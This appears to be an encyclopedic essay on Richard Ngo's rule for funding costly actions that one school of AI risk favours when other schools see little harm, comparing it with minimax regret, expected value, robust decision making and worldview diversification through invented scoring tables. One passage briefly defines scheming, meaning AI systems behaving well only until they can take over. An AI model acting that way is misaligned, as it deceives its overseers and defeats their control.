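# Whether to take costly actions that one school of thought on AI risk favours when other schools see little harm in them

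## Where the question comes from

Researchers on AI risk study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, and how to prevent one. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and, more broadly, hold different worldviews, meaning connected sets of beliefs, values and rules of thumb that lead to different judgements about what to do. People with one worldview want governments to halt the development of the most capable systems, while people with another would worry less about development and concentrate on how society uses AI.

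A funder or an official who cannot tell which school of thought on AI risk is right still has to act. In 2022 Richard Ngo, then an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested a rule for that situation: take a costly action that one credible school considers its best shot, as long as the action does little harm by the other schools' standards. Ngo made the suggestion in a single sentence, in a comment thread about how far people should trust Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts.

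### The main schools

A school is a group of people who share a worldview on AI risk, and Yudkowsky's is the most pessimistic. Its centre is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its members expect superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to be lethal by default. The draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), opens with the central claim of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. A 2026 MIRI blog post makes the slightly weaker claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. In 2023 MIRI made it one of its main objectives to secure an international agreement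 to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and it has campaigned for one since. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) lists among the staff's recent work an op-ed calling on the US government to lead the coordination of a global halt.

Other researchers think alignment is hard but workable. They treat extinction as a real possibility and expect technical research to reduce the risk. One of them is Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical safety team, according to Shah's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah says that the arguments for doom establish that it is plausible, but that anyone who finds the case for it straightforward is mistaken. Shah also sees a significant probability that AI systems will not scheme, where scheming means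 behaving well only until they have enough power to take over. In 2019 conversations that other forum users later quoted, Shah expected machine-learning researchers to actually solve the problems, whereas a pessimist would expect them to apply patches that fail on stronger systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor speak for a school that sees AI as a normal technology. They compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects on work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of products, habits, laws and institutions lies between a more capable model and any change in society. They argue that this chain gives people many places to intervene, so the speed of technical progress matters less than it seems to. They apply this even to AI that improves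 its own design, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them. They also think people can keep control of AI systems without solving alignment, and that keeping control does not look particularly hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against taking a position halfway between these schools. They argue that their own view and that of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence, are each coherent accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture risks being inconsistent. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Their dealings with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, show how far apart the schools are. Alexander treated self-improving AI as a crux of the dispute, but they had barely mentioned it because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence.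 New evidence also does little to settle the dispute. They hold that a disappointing model should not win anyone over to their view and that a breakthrough should not count against it, because their forecast of slow change never depended on AI capabilities ceasing to improve.

### Credence, expected value and deference

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to cause human extinction this century has a credence of 50% in that outcome. Credences affect decisions mainly through expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. If the risk is 90%, the programme lowers it by nine percentage points and, counting only the eight billion people now alive, saves 720 million lives in expectation.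 If the risk is 10%, it saves 80 million, and if the risk is 2%, it saves 16 million.

Even the lowest of these figures would justify a great deal of spending, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* can ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, a figure it says many experts hold. But the calculation assumed that the programme works equally well whatever the risk turns out to be, and the schools also disagree about how well it would work. A pessimist may think that most existing alignment research is useless, and someone who sees AI as a normal technology may think that it addresses the wrong stage of the process.

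Most people can't check all of this themselves, so they defer, letting another person's views influence their beliefs or actions without fully checking that person's reasons. Cotton-Barratt (2022) notes in *Deferring* that people can defer on questions of fact or on what to do, either because they think the other person knows better or because a formal or social expectation requires it. The dispute over Yudkowsky concerned only deference to someone thought to know better, but the participants came to disagree about whether people should defer on facts or on actions.

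### Garfinkel's post on Yudkowsky

In the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain and proposed that people should at least try to face it with dignity. It frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of per cent. He thought some of these readers were more alarmed than they needed to be and were deferring to Yudkowsky more than his track record warranted. Garfinkel argued that overestimating the chance of doom leads people to neglect other risks, makes them anxious, and gives the whole community a reputation for irrationality.

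Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, offers six examples, the first two of which are forecasts that failed outright. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel grants that using the nanotechnology forecast may be unfair, since Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made it. But he thinks it is still informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast, which is also a confident prediction, far from what most people believe, that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone.

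The next example is from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, building an AI that would learn to rewrite its own code and then improve explosively. When pressed on the size of the jump, he allowed that economic output could rise by roughly twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, though only at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Neither of them foresaw deep learning, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, and Garfinkel judges that Hanson's side fits the record better. This seems the most telling example on the list because it concerns AI itself and can now be checked against evidence.

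The rest depend more on one's view of the underlying arguments. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky treated the early case for AI risk as nearly decisive, with a credence in doom of around 50%, when that case still assumed a very sudden takeoff. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky gave prominence to "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Shah and others later argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about that behaviour. The last complaint is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account.

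Garfinkel concluded from this that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the level of AI risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel calls the examples cherry-picked, says that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and puts the chance of later wanting to correct something at about 50%. The examples support the claim that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, but the conclusion is a comparison, and the post does not cover the records of the other people readers might defer to instead.

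Garfinkel conceded much of this in reflections written after the discussion. He acknowledged two obvious reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably thought about the topic for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. The post had done little to weigh these reasons against the bad forecasts, so a reader could fairly consider its central thesis under-supported. In hindsight, Garfinkel would also have explained how the examples came about, and would have qualified the one on coherence arguments or left it out. But he stood by his main charge that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he still thought that being first to take an idea seriously does not make a person the best judge of whether it is true.

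### The exchange in the comments

Ngo objected to the post in a comment. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong, that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most of the people who seem more reliable have never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but thought exact credences matter little for the main use of deference, which is to find out which ideas and arguments deserve attention. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

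Shah objected from another direction. Ngo's position might suit researchers, whose job is to come up with new ideas, but other people have to make decisions now, and for them the numbers count. Shah gave four such decisions:

- whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI
- what reading community builders should give to newcomers
- whether there should be an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, and with what budget
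- whether people should work on technical alignment or on creating a culture of secrecy inside AI laboratories

Ngo and Shah then argued at length, with worked numbers, over how much such choices depend on whom one trusts. Ngo said it makes no sense to borrow Yudkowsky's estimate of how important AI is without also borrowing his estimate of how much good money can do there, which Ngo took to be very low. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's worldview leaves plenty to spend money on. For example, one could offer relevant people millions of dollars for a week of serious work on the arguments, or try to achieve whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Shah added that Yudkowsky did not expect such things to happen, and later explained that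 Yudkowsky thought them good ideas but predicted that nobody would carry them out.

Ngo stated the rule in response to this. Ngo would "just straightforwardly endorse" doing a number of such costly things that offer the best hope according to Yudkowsky's worldview, "as long as they don't cause much harm according to other worldviews".

The sentence changes the question from what people should believe, which Garfinkel had asked, to what they should do. A reader who accepted Garfinkel's answer would lower their credence in doom and presumably do less about it. Ngo's proposal requires people to take Yudkowsky's worldview seriously enough to ask which actions it favours, and then check how much harm everyone else would see in those actions. They can do this without accepting Yudkowsky's forecast. Ngo had not accepted it, and in the same thread put a credence of perhaps 15 or 20% on Yudkowsky's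 worldview.

Neither of them discussed how much harm counts as "much", who should measure it, or whether spending the millions of dollars was itself a harm to people who would have spent them differently. The conversation moved on to a more general scheme for combining the recommendations of several worldviews, which *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (richard_ngo, 2022) set out on 13 July.

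### Who needs an answer

In 2022 the people most likely to use such a rule were philanthropic funders, and Shah's list resembles a funder's agenda. Funders still have to choose between supporting work that only the pessimists value and insisting on projects that look sensible to everyone. If they insist on the latter, they may never fund what the pessimists think has the best chance of working.

The question now matters more to governments because the action pessimists favour has become a matter of law and diplomacy. In the published version of the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty under which states would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence and verify that others had stopped it too. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Narayanan and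 Kapoor would start with measures that people can support despite different beliefs. They argue that even the easy ones will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if those fail there is little hope for anything more radical. A minister who finds both camps credible has to decide whether a halt is a costly step the other schools could tolerate or one that would do serious harm by their standards.

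AI companies have begun to face a version of the same choice. In a recent post, MIRI points to calls for a potential industry slowdown from chief executives of AI companies and from more than a thousand employees. A company that slows down loses time and perhaps its lead, whichever school is right. It benefits only if the risk is real and the delay reduces it.

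## What the rule says and how it differs from similar rules

Ngo made the suggestion in passing, so anyone who wants to act on it has to work out most of the details. Several established ways of deciding under uncertainty resemble the rule but often lead to different actions.

### The parts of the rule

A school is credible if the decision-maker gives its worldview enough credence to let it influence their actions. Ngo set no minimum, but he remarked in the thread that an arbitrary critic would typically get well under 0.1% of the weight. Yudkowsky's worldview got 15 or 20%, so the cut-off presumably lies somewhere between the two. Where it lies matters because every credible school can propose actions and block those that other schools propose.

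A best-shot action is one that a school ranks at or near the top of the actions that could reduce the risk, even if the school thinks it will probably fail. For example, a pessimist who gives brain emulation a one-in-fifty chance of preventing extinction can call it the best shot if they give everything else a smaller chance.

Cost means the money, time and political influence that an action uses up. Harm is a fall in value, by a school's own standards, from the baseline, which is what would happen without the action. The tolerance, *t*, is the largest fall that still counts as little harm.

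Let V_v(a) be the expected value of action *a* as school *v* would calculate it, using its own credences and its own values. Then *a* passes if both of these hold:

- some credible school *w* ranks *a* at or near the top of its list
- for every other credible school *v*, V_v(a) − V_v(baseline) ≥ −t

If *t* is 5, a school blocks the action if it expects to lose 20 points but not if it expects to lose 3. Neither condition uses the probability that a school is right, so once a school counts as credible, the rule treats its proposals the same whether the decision-maker's credence in it is 15% or 60%. The conditions also never add one school's points to another's.

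### What the wording leaves open

"Near the top" could mean rank or value. Value seems the better reading, because a school may value its second choice far less than its first. Here, an action is near the top if the school values it at least three quarters as much as its favourite.

The baseline is harder to set because the schools disagree about what would happen without the action. A pessimist expects extinction, while someone who sees AI as a normal technology expects decades of gradual change. The baseline also depends on what other people are about to do. If a legislature is about to pass a licensing law anyway, a slightly stricter one adds little harm but also little good, so it may no longer be any school's best option.

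A tolerance of 5 has no meaning until someone defines what a point is for each school. One convention is to score each school's favourite action at 100 and set the tolerance as a fraction of that. The choice of unit can decide the outcome. Suppose pessimists think humanity has a 1% chance of survival. No action can lower that chance by more than one percentage point, so hardly any action counts as harmful if harm is measured in percentage points. If harm is measured as a share of that chance, an action that halves it counts as enormously harmful.

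Ngo endorsed "a bunch of" costly actions, so the tolerance could apply to each action or to all of them together. Ten programmes that each set a rival school back 3 points would pass separately, but together they would set it back 30. A limit on the total seems closer to the spirit of the rule, because the school loses the same 30 points whether they come from one programme or ten.

It is also unclear whether "harm" includes the resources used. Ngo's sentence allows costly actions but requires little harm, which suggests that cost and harm are separate. But if the money would otherwise have paid for a rival school's projects, that school loses the value of those projects, and this opportunity cost may be much larger than any direct harm.

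### Five invented actions

Suppose a government is considering five measures and finds three schools credible: the pessimists, the normal-technology school, and the researchers who think alignment is hard but workable, called gradualists here. Each school scores the measures on its own scale, where 0 is the baseline and 100 is its favourite measure. The numbers are invented and leave out the value of the money spent.

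| Measure | Pessimists | Gradualists | Normal-technology school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation programme | 100 | −2 | −3 |
| Strict licensing | 80 | −20 | −60 |
| Transparency law | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Alignment grants | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Open defensive tools | −30 | 20 | 100 |

The emulation programme would try to achieve whole-brain emulation before anyone builds AGI. Pessimists think it offers the most hope, while the other schools expect it to fail and waste a few good scientists' time. Strict licensing would bar companies from training large models without government permission. The normal-technology school scores it at −60 because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, drastic measures that presuppose uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. The transparency law would make developers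 publish their safety tests. The defensive tools are free AI programs that find and repair security flaws. Pessimists dislike them because publishing them also helps everyone build stronger AI.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the emulation programme passes because it is the pessimists' favourite and the other schools expect to lose only 2 and 3 points from it. The alignment grants also pass, since they are the gradualists' favourite and the other schools like them too. Strict licensing is near the top of the pessimists' list, but it fails because the gradualists expect to lose 20 points and the normal-technology school 60. The defensive tools are the normal-technology school's favourite, but they fail because the pessimists expect to lose 30. The transparency law harms nobody, but it fails because no school considers it close to its best option.

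### No-regret measures

A no-regret measure is one that every school under consideration thinks is helpful, or at least harmless. The transparency law and the grants are the no-regret measures here. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such measures. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, lists four categories of policy, one of which is measures that help however AI develops.

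The grants pass Ngo's rule and are also a no-regret measure. The emulation programme passes the rule too, but it is not a no-regret measure because two schools think it does slight harm. Most of what the rule adds comes from cases like this, in which one school sees a large gain and the others see a small loss. If the tolerance for harm were zero, only the grants would pass.

The transparency law is a no-regret measure that fails Ngo's rule, but that is no reason to reject it. Ngo described a set of actions worth endorsing and never claimed they were the only ones worth taking. A government could pass the transparency law because everybody likes it and also fund the emulation programme because one school thinks it vital, so the rule is best understood as an addition to no-regret policy.

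### Minimax regret

The name "no-regret" is unfortunate, because decision theorists use "regret" for something else. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines the regret of an action as the gap between what it achieves and the best that any available action could have achieved, if a given theory of the world is true. Minimax regret, a criterion that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

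min over actions *c* of the max over states *s* of [max over actions *d* of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

Here w(c, s) is the welfare that action *c* yields in state *s*, and the states correspond to the theories that the decision-maker finds credible. If we treat each school's worldview as one state, a measure's regret in that state is 100 minus its score, because every school's favourite scores 100. The last column of the table gives the expected value of each measure, with weights of 0.2 for the pessimists and 0.4 for each of the others.

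| Measure | Pessimists' regret | Gradualists' regret | Normal-technology school's regret | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation programme | 0 | 102 | 103 | 103 | 18 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 120 | 160 | 160 | −16 |
| Transparency law | 90 | 70 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Alignment grants | 95 | 0 | 80 | 95 | 49 |
| Open defensive tools | 130 | 80 | 0 | 130 | 42 |

If the government can take only one measure, minimax regret selects the transparency law, which is no school's favourite. The emulation programme does worse than doing nothing, which would have a regret of 100 for every school, because regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss. To the gradualists, the programme is only 2 points worse than the baseline, but it is 102 points worse than the grants, so its regret is 102. Ngo's rule depends on measuring harm from the baseline. If schools could object on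 the basis of regret instead, each would block every measure that was much worse than its own favourite, and in this example nothing would pass.

Manski contrasts minimax regret with maximin, which selects the action whose worst outcome is best, and notes that the two agree only in special cases. The example is one of those cases, because all three favourites have the same score. If the pessimists had ten times as much at stake, the scores in their column would be multiplied by ten. Maximin would still select the transparency law, whose lowest score would be 30. Minimax regret would switch to the emulation programme, because strict licensing would leave the pessimists with a regret of 200 and every other alternative would leave them with at least 900. Ngo's rule would admit the same two measures as before.

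The result also changes if the government can divide its budget. Manski considers a planner who must choose between two medical treatments without knowing which is better. Giving everyone the same treatment risks one large error. Dividing the patients is the minimax-regret choice because it limits the size of the mistake, although some patients are then certain to get the worse treatment. If the results of the emulation programme and the grants are proportional to spending, the same rule means spending about 48% of the money on emulation and the rest on grants. The largest regret is then about 49, compared with 95 for grants alone and 102 for emulation alone.

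With all five measures available on the same terms, minimax regret puts about 41% of the money into emulation, 29% into grants and 30% into defensive tools, which leaves each school 34 points above its baseline. So when money is divisible, the rule funds every school's favourite and gives nothing to the transparency law, the compromise it had selected before, which was no school's favourite. It even funds the defensive tools, which Ngo's rule excludes, because the pessimists gain more from the emulation programme than they lose from the tools.

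### Expected value

Someone who maximises expected value would choose the grants, which have an expected value of 49. The emulation programme comes fourth, with 18. For the programme to come first, the pessimists' weight would have to rise from 20% to about 40%, with the other two schools still weighted equally. Under Ngo's rule, the pessimists' weight makes no difference once their school is credible.

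These totals assume that a pessimist's point is worth as much as a gradualist's. In Manski's framework this problem doesn't arise, because society chooses a single welfare function and researchers supply only the list of theories that might be true. But schools of thought on AI risk differ in values as well as factual beliefs, so one welfare function may not represent them all. Multiplying the pessimists' column by ten, as before, gives the emulation programme an expected value of 198 and the grants 58. Which measure has the higher expected value therefore depends on a conversion rate between the schools that nobody has a good way of setting.

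Ngo's rule needs less than this, but it doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Someone still has to decide that a loss of 5 is little for each school, and scoring each school's favourite option at 100 is a crude way of putting the schools on an equal footing. But small errors matter less under Ngo's rule. The emulation programme would still pass if the gradualists' −2 were really −4, whereas an error of that size can change the result of an expected-value comparison between two close options.

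When the measures don't compete for money, the two approaches mostly give the same results. Maximising expected value means adopting every measure with a positive total, including the emulation programme. The approaches differ on the defensive tools, which have a total of 42 but which the pessimists can block under Ngo's rule. This veto protects the pessimists from the majority, but it also lets a school with a fifth of the weight stop something the other two want.

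### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems in which experts can't agree on probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it as a set of concepts, processes and tools meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan fails. They can then change the plan and test it again.

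*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, in which analysts compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. They selected 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the range of plausible futures, and measured each policy's regret in each future. The combination could do better than the tax alone if, for example, buyers had varied preferences and cleaner technology became much cheaper as more people adopted it.

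The method is already part of the debate on AI governance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans based on a single forecast lead either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. They could do this even if they disagreed about how likely the emergencies are.

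Like robust decision making, Ngo's rule aims to let people agree on actions while they disagree about the future. But robust decision making looks for plans that do reasonably well in most futures, and the emulation programme does well only if the pessimists are right. An analyst using that method would probably call the programme fragile and try to redesign it, perhaps by starting with a small study that would also be useful to the other schools. Under Ngo's rule, the programme can be useless in two worldviews out of three, as long as it does little damage there.

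### Robust satisficing

To satisfice is to settle for an outcome that is good enough. RAND's researchers recommend plans that are good enough across a wide range of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad examine this recommendation as a general norm, which they call robust satisficing. RAND's researchers defined a robust plan as one with "small regret" in many futures but, as far as Mogensen and Thorstad know, never explained how small the regret must be. Ngo likewise doesn't explain how much harm counts as "much harm".

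Mogensen and Thorstad compare the norm to approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Their voters are the probability assignments that the evidence allows. If the schools vote instead, and each approves any measure that leaves it no more than 5 points below the baseline, the emulation programme, the transparency law and the grants get three votes each. If each school approves only measures that gain it at least 20 points, the emulation programme gets one vote, and the law, the grants and the defensive tools get two each. Ngo's rule resembles the version with the low threshold, but also requires at least one voter to be enthusiastic.

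They also prefer a fixed threshold to one based on regret. A policy's regret depends on what else is available, so adding a new option can make an acceptable policy unacceptable even though its results are the same. The harm test in Ngo's rule avoids this problem because it compares an action only with the baseline, but the requirement that an action be near the top of a school's list does not. If the pessimists thought of a measure worth 1,000 points, the emulation programme would no longer be near the top of their list and would fail, even though it would be as promising and as harmless as before. A fixed minimum gain would prevent this, but it would add another number to choose.

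Mogensen and Thorstad see a further reason to use a fixed threshold for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it. A cautious user of Ngo's rule might therefore add an absolute limit and reject any measure that a credible school expects to make a catastrophe substantially more likely.

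Ngo's rule also has a weakness, since one hostile school can block almost anything once it counts as credible. Mogensen and Thorstad object to two related rules on the ground that both give a single dissenting voter too much power. The Liberal rule permits any act that is best on at least one credible probability assignment, and the Conservative rule permits only acts that are best on all of them. Ngo's rule is Liberal about proposals and close to Conservative about objections, though an objector has to claim real harm, not just prefer something else. A decision-maker could require objections from two schools, or let a school's influence depend on its credence, but the result would then depend on how people count or weigh the schools. Under Ngo's rule as it stands, dividing the gradualists into two groups with the same opinions doesn't change the result.

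### The precautionary principle

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. Like Ngo's rule, it lets a minority view justify costly action, but it focuses on the danger and sets no limit on how much the precaution may harm people who think the danger is imaginary. A government following this principle might well adopt strict licensing, which Ngo's rule excludes because of the −20 and the −60.

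Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, proposes a form of precaution for alignment research. Worley expects AGI to end in either great success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. The loss from rejecting an alignment scheme that would have worked is fairly small, whereas trusting one that doesn't work could be catastrophic. Worley concludes that researchers should prefer missing good schemes to pursuing bad ones, and should choose their philosophical assumptions accordingly.

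Anyone who followed this advice would be wary of the long shots that Ngo wants to support. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because Worley treats pursuing a scheme and relying on it as the same mistake. An emulation programme that fails in the laboratory wastes money, but it becomes dangerous only if people trust it and relax their other precautions. The gradualists and the normal-technology school would have to include the risk of misplaced trust when they estimate the harm, and it could make a −2 much worse. Worley's argument also depends on the expectation that outcomes will be extreme, which the normal-technology school rejects.

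### Worldview diversification

The rule most similar to Ngo's is one that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, calls worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that it finds highly plausible. Its standard example compares a charity that prevents malaria with campaigns to free hens from cages. It estimates that the charity saves a year of human life for about $100, and that the campaigns provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar according to someone who values the two equally, but no good according to someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a morally relevant way.

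The case against diversifying is that a funder who cares only about expected value should put everything into the worldview that offers the most. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right is enough to justify this. Open Philanthropy replies that returns diminish, and guesses that in many causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it yields 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while dividing the money evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that this reply fails if the best worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

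It also gives an argument from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on a policy before they knew who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. Under the same assumption about diminishing returns, the rich person would give up at most half of what they could have achieved, and the others would gain far more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, thinks the practice suits large funders, but does not recommend it to someone who gives $100,000 a year or who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

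Worldview diversification gives each school a budget but no veto. If the government in the example gave each school a third of the money, the pessimists would buy as much of the emulation programme as they could afford, and the normal-technology school would buy defensive tools despite the pessimists' objection. Ngo's rule gives each school a veto instead of a budget, so it limits how much the pessimists may spend on emulation only if the spending itself is judged to do harm. Budgets don't help much with laws, since a licensing system applies to everyone and can't be divided among the schools. The schools could instead vote or bargain over such decisions, by methods that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys in a supplement to its Moral Parliament Tool.

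### The argument in four premises

Ngo never set out a complete argument for the rule, but the thread and the later post on worldviews supply most of one. It needs four premises:

1. When people can't merge several worldviews into one, they should combine the worldviews' recommendations rather than their credences.
2. The schools' best-shot actions seldom conflict, so what one school rates highly is usually close to harmless by the others' standards.
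3. The other schools can bear the cost of these actions in money, time and influence.
4. People can judge in advance, accurately enough, how much harm an action would do by each school's standards.

If all four are true, a decision-maker can often give one school what it most wants with little harm to the other schools' goals, and doesn't first have to decide which school is right.

The premise about recommendations separates the rule from expected value. Without it, the natural course would be to merge the credences and add up the totals, and the emulation programme would come fourth. One reader disputed the premise in a reply to richard_ngo, arguing that worldviews usually yield strong predictions about only a few things and imply little about the rest, so people can often merge them.

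The more often the best-shot actions conflict, the less useful the rule is. If most of them resembled strict licensing, the rule would rarely admit anything, though it would do no damage. A false premise about cost would be more dangerous, because the rule would then approve actions it should reject. For example, if the money for emulation came out of the alignment grants and the gradualists lost 10 points' worth of grants, their −2 would become −12 and the programme would fail the rule's test.

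An error about harm could do the same. Before the programme begins, someone has to establish that the gradualists would lose 2 points and not 20. The pessimists have the strongest motive to make that estimate, but they probably know the gradualists' worldview less well than the gradualists do.

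## Combining the schools' recommendations instead of their probabilities

The first premise is that people who can't merge several worldviews into one should combine the worldviews' recommendations, not the credences behind them. Ngo defended it in the July 2022 post on worldviews, which covers much more than AI risk. For Ngo, a worldview can be a scientific paradigm, an ideology, a moral theory or a friend's general outlook, as long as one can work out what it implies without consulting any other worldview.

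Ngo's ideal is still a single coherent worldview with its uncertainties clearly marked, and people can keep to it in easy cases. For example, someone who half remembers a statistic can accept a correction from a friend who has just looked it up. But if the friend has a different account of how technology changes society, it isn't obvious how to fit the friend's correction into their own account, and merging the two accounts in a hurry may produce a view that contradicts itself. The premise applies when people lack the time, ability or information to merge such accounts.

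### Two ways to combine worldviews

The epistemic approach merges beliefs before anyone considers what to do:

1. Estimate how accurate each worldview is, from its track record.
2. For each important claim, combine the worldviews' credences into one, giving more weight to the more accurate worldviews.
3. Choose the action that looks best by the combined credences.

The policy approach keeps the worldviews apart for longer:

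1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, again from its track record.
2. Work out what each worldview recommends, and which decisions matter most by its standards.
3. Combine the recommendations into one plan, giving each worldview the most say over the decisions that matter most to it.

Ngo illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. Worldview A implies that they would very probably get in and very probably regret going, while worldview B implies that they have almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Ngo gives no numbers, so suppose that applying takes 12 points' worth of effort and commits the applicant to go if admitted.

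| | Chance of admission | Value of attending | Value of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview A | 90% | −20 | −30 |
| Worldview B | 10% | 100 | −2 |
| Chance and value averaged separately | 50% | 40 | 8 |

Applying is not worthwhile under either worldview, but it appears worthwhile if their chances and values are averaged separately. The averages give a 50% chance of something worth 40 points, which has an expected value of 20 points, or 8 after subtracting 12 for the effort.

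The mistake is to treat the average of a product as the product of the averages. If the worldviews disagree about a chance *p* and a value *v*, then

average of (p × v) = (average p) × (average v) + cov(p, v)

The covariance, cov(p, v), is negative when worldviews with a higher chance tend to have a lower value. Here it is −24, the average of the two worldviews' own scores (−16) minus the merged score (8).

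The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose that pessimists put the risk of extinction at 90% and think a programme of alignment research would remove 1% of that risk, while gradualists put the risk at 5% and think the programme would remove 20% of it. The programme lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points on the pessimists' figures and by 1 point on the gradualists'. Averaging the risks and the effects separately gives 47.5% and 10.5%. Multiplying these averages makes the programme seem to lower the risk by about 5 points, roughly five times what either school expects. In the thread about Yudkowsky, Ngo had objected to borrowing Yudkowsky's estimate of how important AI is without his estimate of how little money can do about it, and such borrowing produces this kind of error.

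The epistemic approach can still give the right advice in the university example. A careful person would finish the calculation within each worldview and average only the final expected values, which gives −16. Ngo accepts this but thinks people mostly apply the approach less carefully. Ngo's examples are Garfinkel, who used deference to estimate how likely the risk is, and Greg Lewis, who would have people defer to the combined opinion of others on nearly all their beliefs.

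Ngo also objects that, on Lewis's position, if a hundred people are equally trustworthy, one's own view gets 1% of the weight and should hardly ever decide anything important. Lewis accepts that conclusion, but Ngo expects most people to find it hard to believe. Under the policy approach, Ngo would give one's own worldview more weight because one understands it best and can get usable advice from it. This is a good reason to favour worldviews one understands, but someone who combines credences could favour them too.

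### Why expected values are hard to add

Averaging final expected values requires a common unit. One worldview may imply that changing culture is the best way to influence the future, and another that technical research is. Each provides a way to compare its own projects, but neither determines how much cultural change is worth a given advance in research. Schools of thought on AI risk can partly avoid this problem by stating their estimates as a probability of extinction, as the pessimists and gradualists did above. The problem remains when they disagree about values, such as how large a benefit from AI would justify a small chance of extinction.

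A utility function represents someone's preferences as numbers, and its scale is arbitrary. If u(a) represents the preferences, so does k × u(a) + c, for any positive *k* and any *c*. Multiplying one person's utilities by 1,000 changes none of their choices, but greatly increases their influence on the total when their utilities are added to another person's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of claiming that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. Utility functions alone give this claim no meaning.

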